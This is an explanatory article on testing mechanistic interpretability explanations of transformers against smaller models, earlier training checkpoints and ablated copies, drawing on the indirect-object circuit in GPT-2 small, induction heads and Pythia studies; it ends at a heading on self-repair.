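# Using weaker or ablated models to test mechanistic explanations of strong models

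## What is a mechanistic explanation, and what is a weaker model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines and intervenes on a neural network's internal parts to try to work out how the network computes its outputs. A mechanistic explanation describes which parts of a model produce a behaviour, and by what steps. Most of these explanations concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers usually develop an explanation on one fully trained model. They can then check it against a weaker model, which may be a smaller model, a copy saved earlier in training, or a copy with some of its parts disabled. If the explanation names the right parts, researchers should also be able to use it to predict correctly what happens to the behaviour where those parts are absent.

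The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mechanistic work with behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and records only inputs and outputs. Two models can give identical answers on every test sentence and still compute them differently, so correct answers alone can't establish a mechanism, and the evidence has to come from the model's internals.

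### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Each input token has its own vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as an entry in a table learned in training (the embedding) and then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the running example here, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in all) and one feed-forward block of artificial neurons, the MLP.

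None of these components overwrites the vector. Each one reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. If h_0 is the embedding, a_k the summed output of the attention heads in layer k, and m_k the output of that layer's MLP, then after L layers the stream holds

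h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Each component of a transformer reads from a shared stream and adds its output to it (leaving out a rescaling step before each component reads). This additive form is a large part of why transformers are suited to mechanistic research. Each head contributes one term to a sum, so a researcher can delete or replace that term and run the rest of the model. But later terms depend on earlier ones. The heads in layer 5 read the output of earlier layers from the stream, so a change in layer 2 can alter everything after it.

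An MLP works on each token's vector separately, and only attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. The computation inside a head has two separable parts. The first determines where the head reads. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each available position, including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position receives. The second part determines what the head moves. The head computes a value vector at each of these positions, mixes the values in proportion to the attention, and writes the result into the stream at the current position.

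After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one number per vocabulary token, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which makes it a convenient score for tasks with one right answer and one plausible wrong one. A difference of zero means the two tokens are equally probable, and a difference of 3.56 means the model gives the right token about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

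### The circuit for indirect objects

The figure of 3.56 comes from work on the best-known circuit in a language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Over 100,000 such sentences, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases.

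Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the answer is a single token and the sentences vary in controlled ways. The paper reports an accuracy of only about 80% for GPT-2 small, presumably using a stricter measure than the logit difference. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it can favor the correct one even when a third token scores higher than both.

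Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a small subgraph of the model that is responsible for a task. In their work, the nodes of the full graph are attention heads at particular token positions, and the edges are the flow of information between them. To run a circuit on its own, the researcher disables every node outside it. Wang and colleagues do this by replacing each node's output with its average over similar sentences about unrelated names.

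The IOI circuit carries out a rule that a person could follow: collect the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that this token has occurred before, and where. Induction heads write the same signal through a longer path. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, the repeated name) in layers 7 and 8, counting from zero, attend to the second "John" and read the signal. Their output changes the queries of three name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10, steering their attention away from both occurrences of "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whatever they attend to into the output.

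Wang and colleagues supported each step with an experiment. To check that the name movers copy names, they simulated each of those heads attending fully to a name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also found that the signal about "John" consists mostly of the name's position and only secondarily of the name itself. When they patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with different position information, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop.

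The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Besides those already described, it includes previous-token heads, which feed the induction heads; two negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit; and eight backup name movers, which take over the copying when the regular name movers are disabled. With every other attention head disabled and the MLPs left running, the 26 heads recover 87% of the original logit difference, a percentage called the circuit's faithfulness.

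The account also led to a prediction about new inputs. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. The result is good but modest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these inputs without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the analysis had not covered.

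The circuit also has larger gaps, which show that an explanation can pass several careful tests and still leave out much of what the model does. It consists only of attention heads, but MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters by Elhage and colleagues' count. Disabling any one MLP after the first layer did not stop the model from doing the task, but disabling all of them together did. Wang and colleagues left it to later work to determine what those MLPs contribute. Disabling all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over their role.

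### How an induction head works

Induction heads appear in the IOI circuit as supporting parts, but they are a mechanism in their own right, and probably the one that researchers have looked for in the most models. They continue patterns. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, illustrate them with a text that mentions "Mr Dursley", a name the model receives as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "Mr D" comes up again, the model should predict "urs". Two heads in different layers produce that prediction together:

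1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes into the stream a record that the preceding token was "D".
2. At the second "D", the induction head, in a later layer, forms a query for the token "D". Its keys draw on the records that the earlier head wrote, so the best match is the position that came after a "D", which is "urs".
3. The induction head attends to that position and copies its token, which raises the logit of "urs".

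The mechanism depends on the shifted keys. A head that matched "D" with "D" would attend to the first "D" and copy "D" again. Because the record has to be in the stream before the induction head can read it, the mechanism needs at least two layers, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. Some heads in one-layer models did imitate the behaviour in a narrow case. Where a tokenizer splits a word such as "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" only when no space comes before it, these heads attend from "R" back to an earlier unsplit "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". A model without the mechanism can therefore still show a little of the behaviour, which complicates any test based only on behaviour.

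The mechanism does not depend on what the tokens mean. Elhage and colleagues showed that induction heads work on repeated sequences of random tokens, which are unlike anything in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) turned that test into the definition most later work uses. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). They also made a much bigger claim, proposing that such heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context.

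This definition identifies induction heads by what they do on random tokens, but a head may serve a different function on other text. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "and", the token after the first "John", even though the task doesn't require predicting "and". Wang and colleagues found that the heads' output is instead part of the pointer to the first "John". Finding an induction head in another model therefore doesn't show what the head contributes to any given task.

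### Three kinds of weaker model

The comparison models in this field differ from the strong model in quite different respects.

| Weaker model | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller sibling | Training data and their order, tokenizer, general design | Number and width of layers, number of heads, starting weights, often the learning rate |
| Earlier checkpoint | Architecture, starting weights, all training up to that point | Amount of training |
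| Ablated copy | All the weights of the parts left running | The disabled parts |

A smaller model from the same family has no head that corresponds to a particular head in the larger model, such as head 9 in layer 9. Researchers have to match parts by function, with measures like the copying score for name movers. In an earlier checkpoint, every head has an exact counterpart, made up of the same parameters earlier in training, though it may do a different job by the end of training. An ablated copy gives the closest comparison, since only the ablated part differs. It is also the least natural of the three, because the remaining parts were never trained to work without the missing one.

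A smaller model is also not always weaker at the task being studied. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, found that a model with 410 million parameters did nearly as well as one with 12 billion. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran a family of models on IOI and three other simple tasks, and all but the smallest tended to end training at about the same score. Comparing two models that are equally good at a task can still show whether they do it the same way, but not what happens when the ability is missing.

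Comparisons across sizes or stages of training also need a control, and the natural one is the same model trained again from a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the make-up of the training batches. Suppose the name movers of a small model sit relatively earlier in the stack than those of a larger one. That may be an effect of size, or it may equally be ordinary variation between training runs. Training the small model several times shows how much the copies vary. Similarly, if a circuit changes late in training, further runs show whether the change is typical of that stage or specific to that run. An ablated copy keeps the strong model's own weights, so it needs no retraining, and its control is to disable other parts of the same model.

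Seeds make enough difference for this to matter. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty training runs, ten for each of five model sizes. Accuracy was generally consistent across runs of the same size, but their answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two runs of the largest model were outliers, with sudden spikes in training loss. A researcher who had only one of those two runs could not have known that it was unusual.

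### The universality hypothesis

A smaller model from the same family can support or undermine an explanation of a larger one only if the two solve the task in comparable ways. The universality hypothesis is the general form of this assumption. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, proposes it as the last of three deliberately speculative claims. The first is that networks consist of features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations. The second is that the network's weights connect features to form circuits. The third is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The essay compares these to three claims about cells from 1839, two of which biologists still accept and one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

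Olah and colleagues had little evidence, and they called it anecdotal. Detectors for curves, and for boundaries between finely and coarsely patterned areas, had appeared in several image networks of different designs. Earlier researchers had reported that neurons in separately trained networks correlate, but Olah and colleagues did not think correlation was sufficient, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector would respond to many of the same pictures and still be different features. To get better evidence, researchers would have to establish what several features respond to, find those features in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

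Olah and colleagues suggested that if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few especially important models and hope that those stopped changing every year. Rai and colleagues make the same point about language models. Many of the known features and circuits come from toy or small models, and without universality, each larger model needs its own investigation.

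Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Weak universality holds that separately trained models learn the same algorithms. For IOI, this would mean that another model also detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one, perhaps with different heads and different internal representations. Strong universality holds that the internal representations themselves converge. In their view, recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak version, while the case for the strong version rests mainly on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. Experiments on ablated copies don't depend on either version, because they involve no separately trained model.

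### Why so much of the evidence comes from Pythia

To separate the effects of size, training time and seed, researchers need models that differ in one respect at a time, and hardly any developers train models that way. The main exception is Pythia, a suite that the non-profit EleutherAI built for this purpose. The original release, described in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), had eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and later additions extended the range down to 14 million. Every size was trained on the same public text, in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Users can reconstruct exactly which text a model was trained on at each step.

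Few other suites have checkpoints from early enough in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of early training, needed checkpoints around step 1,000 and explains why other suites were unsuitable. OLMo 3 has none between the start and step 1,000. TinyLlama's first checkpoint after the start is at 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's are about 94 billion tokens apart. Induction heads form at roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens, so neither TinyLlama nor SmolLM3 has a checkpoint from when they form. Pythia trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, which puts only two of its checkpoints in that range. A set of GPT-2 retrainings has several seeds and about 600 checkpoints per run, but only two model sizes.

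The Pythia models differ in more than size. The learning rate falls from 0.001 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.00012 for the largest, and the number of attention heads does not rise steadily with size. The 410-million model has 24 layers of 16 heads each, while the 1-billion model has 16 layers of 8, a third as many heads in total. A difference between these two models' circuits could be due to their architecture as easily as to their size.

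Pythia is also old, and its small models are weak. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) mentions a known problem with the 16-bit arithmetic used to train it. Recent studies often add newer families as a check. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and two models from the LLM360 project alongside Pythia, and left out every Pythia model below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly. The extra seeds from van der Wal and colleagues stop at 410 million. For tasks as demanding as those in the 2026 study, 410 million is therefore the only Pythia size that is good enough to examine and available in more than one seed.

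## What should a correct explanation predict about a weaker model?

The IOI circuit describes GPT-2 small and on its own implies nothing about any other model. To test it on a smaller model, a researcher has to assume that the smaller model does the task by the same mechanism, perhaps with some parts weak or missing. If the resulting prediction is false, that alone doesn't show whether the explanation of GPT-2 small is wrong or the smaller model does the task another way.

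Philosophers of science call this the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with the assumptions that connect it to the measurement. The problem has no general solution, but researchers can make it much less serious by checking the assumption separately and choosing predictions that few rival accounts share.

### Four possible situations

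Whether the explanation is right and whether the two models share a mechanism are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

| | The models share a mechanism | The models use different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| **The explanation is right** | The prediction comes true, apart from measurement error | The prediction usually fails, but may come true by luck |
| **The explanation is wrong** | The prediction fails if the real mechanism implies a different result, and otherwise comes true | Either result is possible, and a vague prediction often comes true |

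A false prediction is unsurprising in three of the four situations, and a true one is possible in all four. For example, a researcher might find the right heads but wrongly believe that the S-inhibition heads write "Mary" into the output themselves. This researcher would also predict that a model without S-inhibition heads fails at IOI, and that prediction could easily come true even though the explanation is wrong.

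Researchers can test the assumption that two models share a mechanism by looking inside the weaker one. *Talking Heads* (2024), a study of how attention heads in different layers communicate, reports such a check on Pythia-160M using path patching, which changes what one component passes to another and leaves its other connections alone. The results gave evidence that an induction head feeds an inhibition head, which in turn feeds a name-mover head. Tigges and colleagues made similar checks at other Pythia sizes, measuring how much of the effect at each step came from heads of a known type.

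The evidence that a weaker model shares the strong model's mechanism has to be independent of the prediction being tested. If researchers treat a failed prediction as enough to conclude that the weaker model works differently, no result could count against the explanation.

Researchers assume the least when they use an ablated copy, only that its remaining parts still work as before, and the most when they use a smaller model, which was trained separately.

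### Which predictions are worth testing?

A prediction is strong to the extent that it would probably be false if the explanation were wrong. By that standard, the predictions that researchers can draw from a circuit vary a great deal:

- **The weaker model fails at the task.** This is the easiest prediction to get right, because small models and early checkpoints fail at most things.
- **It fails by a given amount.** A number is riskier than a direction. It is also hard to carry from one model to another, since two models that work alike can still differ in the size of their logits. Numerical predictions therefore suit ablated copies best.
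- **It makes a particular kind of error.** Someone who knows which step is missing should be able to say what wrong answers the model will give. General weakness would not usually produce the same ones.
- **Other abilities survive.** Only the abilities that depend on the missing part should suffer. For example, a model that has induction heads but no S-inhibition heads should fail at IOI and still continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. A model that is simply bad at everything would fail at both.

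IOI shows how specific an error prediction can be. If a model has working name movers but no S-inhibition heads, nothing steers the name movers away from "John", so they should copy both names. Both logits should rise to about the same level.

Measurements on GPT-2 small support this expectation, although they stop short of the exact case. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with output from altered sentences. In these sentences, the signal about the position of the first "John" was either correct or reversed, and the signal about the name itself was correct, random or reversed. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals correct and −3.16 with both reversed, so the heads could make the model prefer the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. All six combinations roughly fitted a sum:

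logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

Here P is 1 for a correct position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and T is 1 for a correct name signal, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. With neither signal, both terms are zero, so the predicted difference is zero. This prediction is an extrapolation, because Wang and colleagues never removed the position signal altogether.

A model without name movers, and without the backup heads that can replace them, may still detect the repeated name, but nothing copies either name into the output, so neither name's logit should rise. The difference between the two logits should again be about zero. The usual IOI score therefore can't distinguish a model that lacks S-inhibition from one that lacks name movers, even though the circuit implies different behaviour in the two cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare both logits with that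 of a name that isn't in the sentence, such as "Alice". Without S-inhibition, "Mary" and "John" should both score well above "Alice", whereas without name movers all three should score about the same.

### What happens when suppression is missing

Early Pythia checkpoints come close to the case of copying without suppression. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied the 160-million-parameter model at training step 2,000. The model had learned to prefer the wrong name rather than score the two equally. It gave the correct name the higher score in only 31.7% of sentences, where guessing would give 50%, and the average logit difference was −0.75.

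The preference also appeared in nine further training runs of the same size, which all fell below chance and averaged 27.7% accuracy at their lowest points. The model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily from step 1,000 to step 10,000, a period that covers both the drop and the recovery, so the model was not getting worse at language generally.

The prediction of a tie probably fails because it treats each name as one candidate. "John" appears twice, so heads that copy names have two places to copy it from. Dahiya and Blondin's results fit this reading. When they scrambled the model's activations at the first mention of the repeated name, the logit difference moved towards the correct name by 2.15, compared with 0.92 when they scrambled the second mention. They also selected a group of heads whose output favored the wrong name and changed the name that these heads read at the first mention.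 The heads' contribution shifted to the new name, as expected if they copy names.

Suppression was almost absent at this stage. Dahiya and Blondin identified the head that does most to support the correct name at the end of training. At that point, the head gives 93% of its attention from the final word to the second "John", compared with less than 1% at step 2,000. When they put the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model and changed nothing else, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, and accuracy rose to 68.7%. In the 160-million, 410-million and 1-billion models, the same transplant produced 35%, 68% and 41% of the total improvement between the low point and the end of training.

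These results are good evidence that Pythia models also solve IOI by copying names and suppressing the repeated one, but weaker evidence that they share the specific connections of the GPT-2 circuit. S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work by redirecting the name movers, whereas the Pythia head also lowers the repeated name's logit directly. *Talking Heads* describes a different inhibition head in Pythia-160M, though the two studies selected heads by different criteria.

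### An example with invented numbers

The difference between a weak prediction and a strong one is easier to see with probabilities, which are all invented here. A researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that an explanation of a large model is right, and a 70% chance that a small model shares the large one's mechanism. The researcher treats the two claims as independent, so the chance that both are true is 35%.

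| Observation | Chance of it if the explanation is right and the mechanism shared | Chance of it otherwise | Chance that the explanation is right, given the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small model fails at the task | 95% | 80% | 53% |
| The small model fails with the predicted error pattern | 80% | 5% | 92% |

The failure raises the researcher's confidence in the explanation from 50% to 53%, which is hardly enough to justify the experiment. Small models usually fail, whether or not the explanation is right. The error pattern raises the researcher's confidence to 92%. For that row, the overall chance of seeing the pattern is 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.3125. The chance of seeing the pattern and the explanation being right is 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.2875, where 0.15 is the chance that the explanation is right but the mechanism isn't shared. Dividing 0.2875 by 0.3125 gives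 0.92.

Suppose instead that the small model doesn't show the pattern. The chance that the explanation is right falls from 50% to 31%, and the chance that the models share a mechanism falls from 70% to 59%. If the researcher had first examined the small model's internals and become 95% sure that the mechanism was shared, the same result would have lowered the chance that the explanation is right to 20%. Checking for a shared mechanism first can therefore make a failed prediction stronger evidence against the explanation.

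The most debatable number in the table is the 5%, the chance of seeing the pattern if the explanation is wrong or the mechanism isn't shared. A researcher who has thought of few rival explanations will tend to set it too low. In the IOI case, a model might favor any name it has recently seen, through a mechanism that doesn't involve name movers. Such a model would also confuse "Mary" with "John" and rank both above "Alice", so the error pattern would not be evidence against this rival explanation. The researcher would need another test, such as intervening on the supposed name movers.

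### Committing to the prediction in advance

The explanation based on the two mentions of "John" came after the result, and it is easy to find some reason why a circuit would have produced any given result. If a researcher had written down a prediction of 40% to 60% accuracy for a model without suppression, Dahiya and Blondin's 31.7% would have counted as a failed prediction.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70M, argues for numerical pass marks of this sort. A sceptic can't tell from a label such as "this head is an induction head" whether the discovery is real or a story fitted to noise. If researchers set the pass mark before the analysis, a claim that misses it has clearly failed, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. Researchers who use a weaker model should also state in advance what they would have to find inside it to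 accept that it shares the strong model's mechanism and is a fair test. Otherwise they can still blame every failure on a difference between the models.

Several recent position papers and reviews call for the field to do more to test explanations by their predictions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network partly as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs. They write that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. The tests they recommend include predicting the effect of disabling a component and predicting unusual failures.

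Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They say a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects under intervention, and clear criteria for success and failure. They use "prediction" in the scientific sense of a statement about what should happen under specified conditions, rather than a model's output. They grade four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and attention maps. None meets all three standards, and none is graded higher than "maybe" for predictiveness. Circuit analysis isn't among the four, but Lee and colleagues think causal and mechanistic methods produce falsifiable hypotheses more often than attention maps do.

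*Position* (2026) likewise includes falsifiability in a checklist for explainability papers. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), language models rated 186 claims from interpretability papers, comparing the kind of causal conclusion in each claim with the kind of evidence behind it. Four of these models rated between 34% and 51% of the claims as going beyond their evidence. Agreement on circuit-discovery claims was only 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages mean little. The paper's list of common overstatements is more useful here. It includes announcing "the" circuit for a task without testing alternatives, and claiming generality after testing on one distribution of inputs.

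### What counts as the same mechanism?

The assumption that two models share a mechanism is vague until someone specifies what has to match. Identical head numbers would be the wrong criterion, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which components of two models may correspond, partly by analogy with how neurophysiologists classify cells:

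- **Functional:** they do the same job, wherever they are in the model.
- **Positional:** they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Developmental:** they appear at about the same point in training.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way, as when an induction head depends on a previous-token head.
- **Configurational:** they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

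Trott regards shared function as the minimum for two circuits to count as the same, and probably the only strict requirement. Similarities in other respects add detail and confidence. Two circuits that do the same job are more plausibly the same if they also form at the same time and connect to similar parts.

Different predictions depend on different kinds of correspondence between models. Predicting the errors of a model without S-inhibition requires a functional and a relational match. The model must have heads that copy names, and their attention must normally depend on heads that suppress the repeated name, but it doesn't matter which layers these heads are in. Predicting that an ability will appear at step 1,000 because it did so in another model requires a developmental match. Ablating layer 3 of a second model because the important heads were in layer 3 of the first relies on a positional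 match.

Trott tested two of the five, timing and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. These heads supply half of the induction mechanism and are simple enough to occur in very small models. The study covered nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with 16 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint, Trott ran the model on ten English stories, measured each head's average attention to the previous token, and used the highest-scoring head to represent the model.

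In all four model sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared at around 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all 36 runs accounted for 95% of the variation. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The average correlation between two runs' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so these correlations are less impressive than they sound. The shared timing is the more substantial finding, though its precision is limited because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

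The layer where the heads formed varied much more. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run. Across sizes, attention to the previous token showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers and was generally lower in later ones. A researcher who found the head in layer 3 of one run and ablated layer 3 of another could have seen the prediction fail even though both runs had developed the same kind of head.

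Trott considers only a match in function necessary, and the study doesn't establish one. It measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to the model's output, and Trott acknowledges that attention alone doesn't establish function. The study also covers about the simplest kind of attention head, in models that differ only in size and seed. Trott deliberately chose this easy case, reasoning that if mechanisms carry over between any models, they should carry over between these. It is hard to generalize far beyond the Pythia models because no one has a representative sample of language models.

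### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

To apply Trott's categories, a researcher first has to find the components in both models. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require identifying either model's mechanism. They define an interpretation as a high-level description of a model's algorithm, and an implementation as any model that fits that description. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. They compare sets of implementations rather than single circuits because more than one interpretation can fit the same circuit.

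Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, Congruity, works with samples. For two models, A and B, each round has four steps:

1. The researcher makes variants of A by altering components that don't affect its performance on the task. These variants should keep A's interpretation. The researcher makes variants of B in the same way.
2. The researcher runs the variants on the same inputs and records their hidden activations. The distance between two variants is the error that remains after the best linear conversion of one set of activations into the other, taking both directions into account.
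3. The researcher compares one variant of A with a second variant of A, and then with a variant of B. The comparison scores 1 if the two variants of A are at least as close as the mixed pair, and 0 if they aren't.
4. The researcher repeats the comparison with A and B swapped and adds the two scores.

If s is the total score after n rounds, then

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If A and B share an interpretation, a variant of B should be as close to a variant of A as another variant of A is. Each comparison then scores 1 about half the time, so the average total per round is 1 and congruity is 1. If A and B have different interpretations, variants of the same model are always closer to each other than to variants of the other model, so every round scores 2 and congruity is 0.

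Sun and Toneva first tried the method on transformers whose algorithms they knew because they had written them. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions in RASP, a programming language for describing computations that a transformer can perform. Four solutions sort the list and then check it in different ways, for instance by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. For each solution, they trained 100 models with 2 to 6 layers and 2 to 8 heads per layer, using a method that preserves the program's steps. All the models were at least 96% accurate, so it was hard to tell from their answers which algorithm they used.

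Congruity was high between models with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 among sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and non-sorting solutions. A middling score can therefore come from algorithms that share some steps but are not the same.

For their test on real models, Sun and Toneva used the IOI task and GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the IOI circuit with those heads' outputs on a sentence with the two names swapped. They then compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. The low congruity between families agrees with earlier circuit studies, which, according to Sun and Toneva, found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in the Pythia models.

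Two pairs did not fit. Pythia-160M had unusually high congruity with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva say the reason is unclear but suggest that the name-mover heads may have similar representations. Similar size can't be the reason, because Pythia-160M is closer in size to GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 medium.

The IOI result is less convincing than the one on hand-written algorithms because every pair of models that was supposed to have different mechanisms also came from different families, with different training data, tokenizers and designs. Any of these differences could make activations harder to convert from one family to the other, regardless of how the models solve IOI. A better test would use two models from the same family that solve IOI differently, or two from different families that solve it the same way. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers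 could interpret Pythia-160M and apply the result to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but high congruity within a family is weak evidence for doing so unless the method can also detect when two models in the same family use different mechanisms.

The method can also miss a shared mechanism. Two models would score low if they carried out the same steps with activations that no linear conversion could match. In terms of the universality hypothesis, Congruity tests for similar internal representations, while many predictions about weaker models require only the same algorithm.

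For weaker models, however, the main limitation is that both models have to be able to do the task. Sun and Toneva prove that if two interpretations are within a distance ε of each other, then

ε ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (λ + 1)

Here d is the distance between the two models' representations, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the errors in converting linearly between each model's representations and its output. Δ is an upper limit on how far the two models' outputs differ on the task, and λ measures how strongly a change in the circuit can affect the representations. If the outputs are very different, Δ can exceed d, making the right-hand side negative. The bound is then uninformative, because a distance is never negative. Congruity can thus help a researcher choose a smaller model that does IOI in the same way as a larger one. It offers little help in finding out whether a model fails at IOI because one part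 of the same mechanism is missing.

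## What does removing a circuit show?

To test an explanation on an ablated copy of a model, the researcher disables the parts that the explanation names and checks whether the behaviour disappears. This doesn't require assuming that two models share a mechanism, but the result is still hard to interpret. A model can often do a task without parts that it normally uses for it, so the behaviour may survive the removal of a correct circuit. Disabling enough of any model also harms almost everything it does, so an incorrect circuit may look important.

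### Ways to disable a component

Researchers disable a component by replacing its output, and methods differ in what they replace it with. Zero ablation, the simplest method, uses zeros, which deletes the component's term from the residual stream. But zero isn't a neutral value, because an attention head may add nearly the same vector to the stream on every input, with only small variations that carry information. Later components were trained with that constant part present, and zero ablation removes it along with the information. The model may then fail because the stream is unlike any it had in training, whether or not the task required the head. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and suspected this was the cause.

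Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies within the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Because every IOI sentence repeats a name, averaging over IOI sentences would have kept the signal that some name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit computes. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, one sentence template at a time, so that each position always held the same kind of word.

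Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input, often chosen at random. The component can produce that vector, but the vector carries information about the other input, so researchers average the results over many replacements. Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the model's activations after an ablation may still form a combination that no input could produce.

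Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the three methods on one scale. They take matched pairs of inputs, such as a true statement and a false version of it. A neuron's normal activation counts as a dose of 1, its activation on the partner input as −1, and the midpoint as 0. If m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner activation minus the normal one, then replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

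λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m is 2 and Δ is −2. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes it past its value on the false statement. A researcher who meant to delete the neuron's information has instead inserted an exaggerated signal for "false". The dose also differs from pair to pair, so zero ablation is a different intervention on each. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but not for every pair.

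All three methods change what every later component reads, while path patching changes a head's output only along chosen connections. The researcher runs the model on one input, substitutes the head's output from a second input on those connections, and recomputes everything after the receiving component. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by patching each head's output only where it fed the queries of the name movers, and looking for heads whose patching lowered the logit difference. An ordinary ablation would have shown that these heads matter, but not that they matter through the name movers.

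### Self-repair

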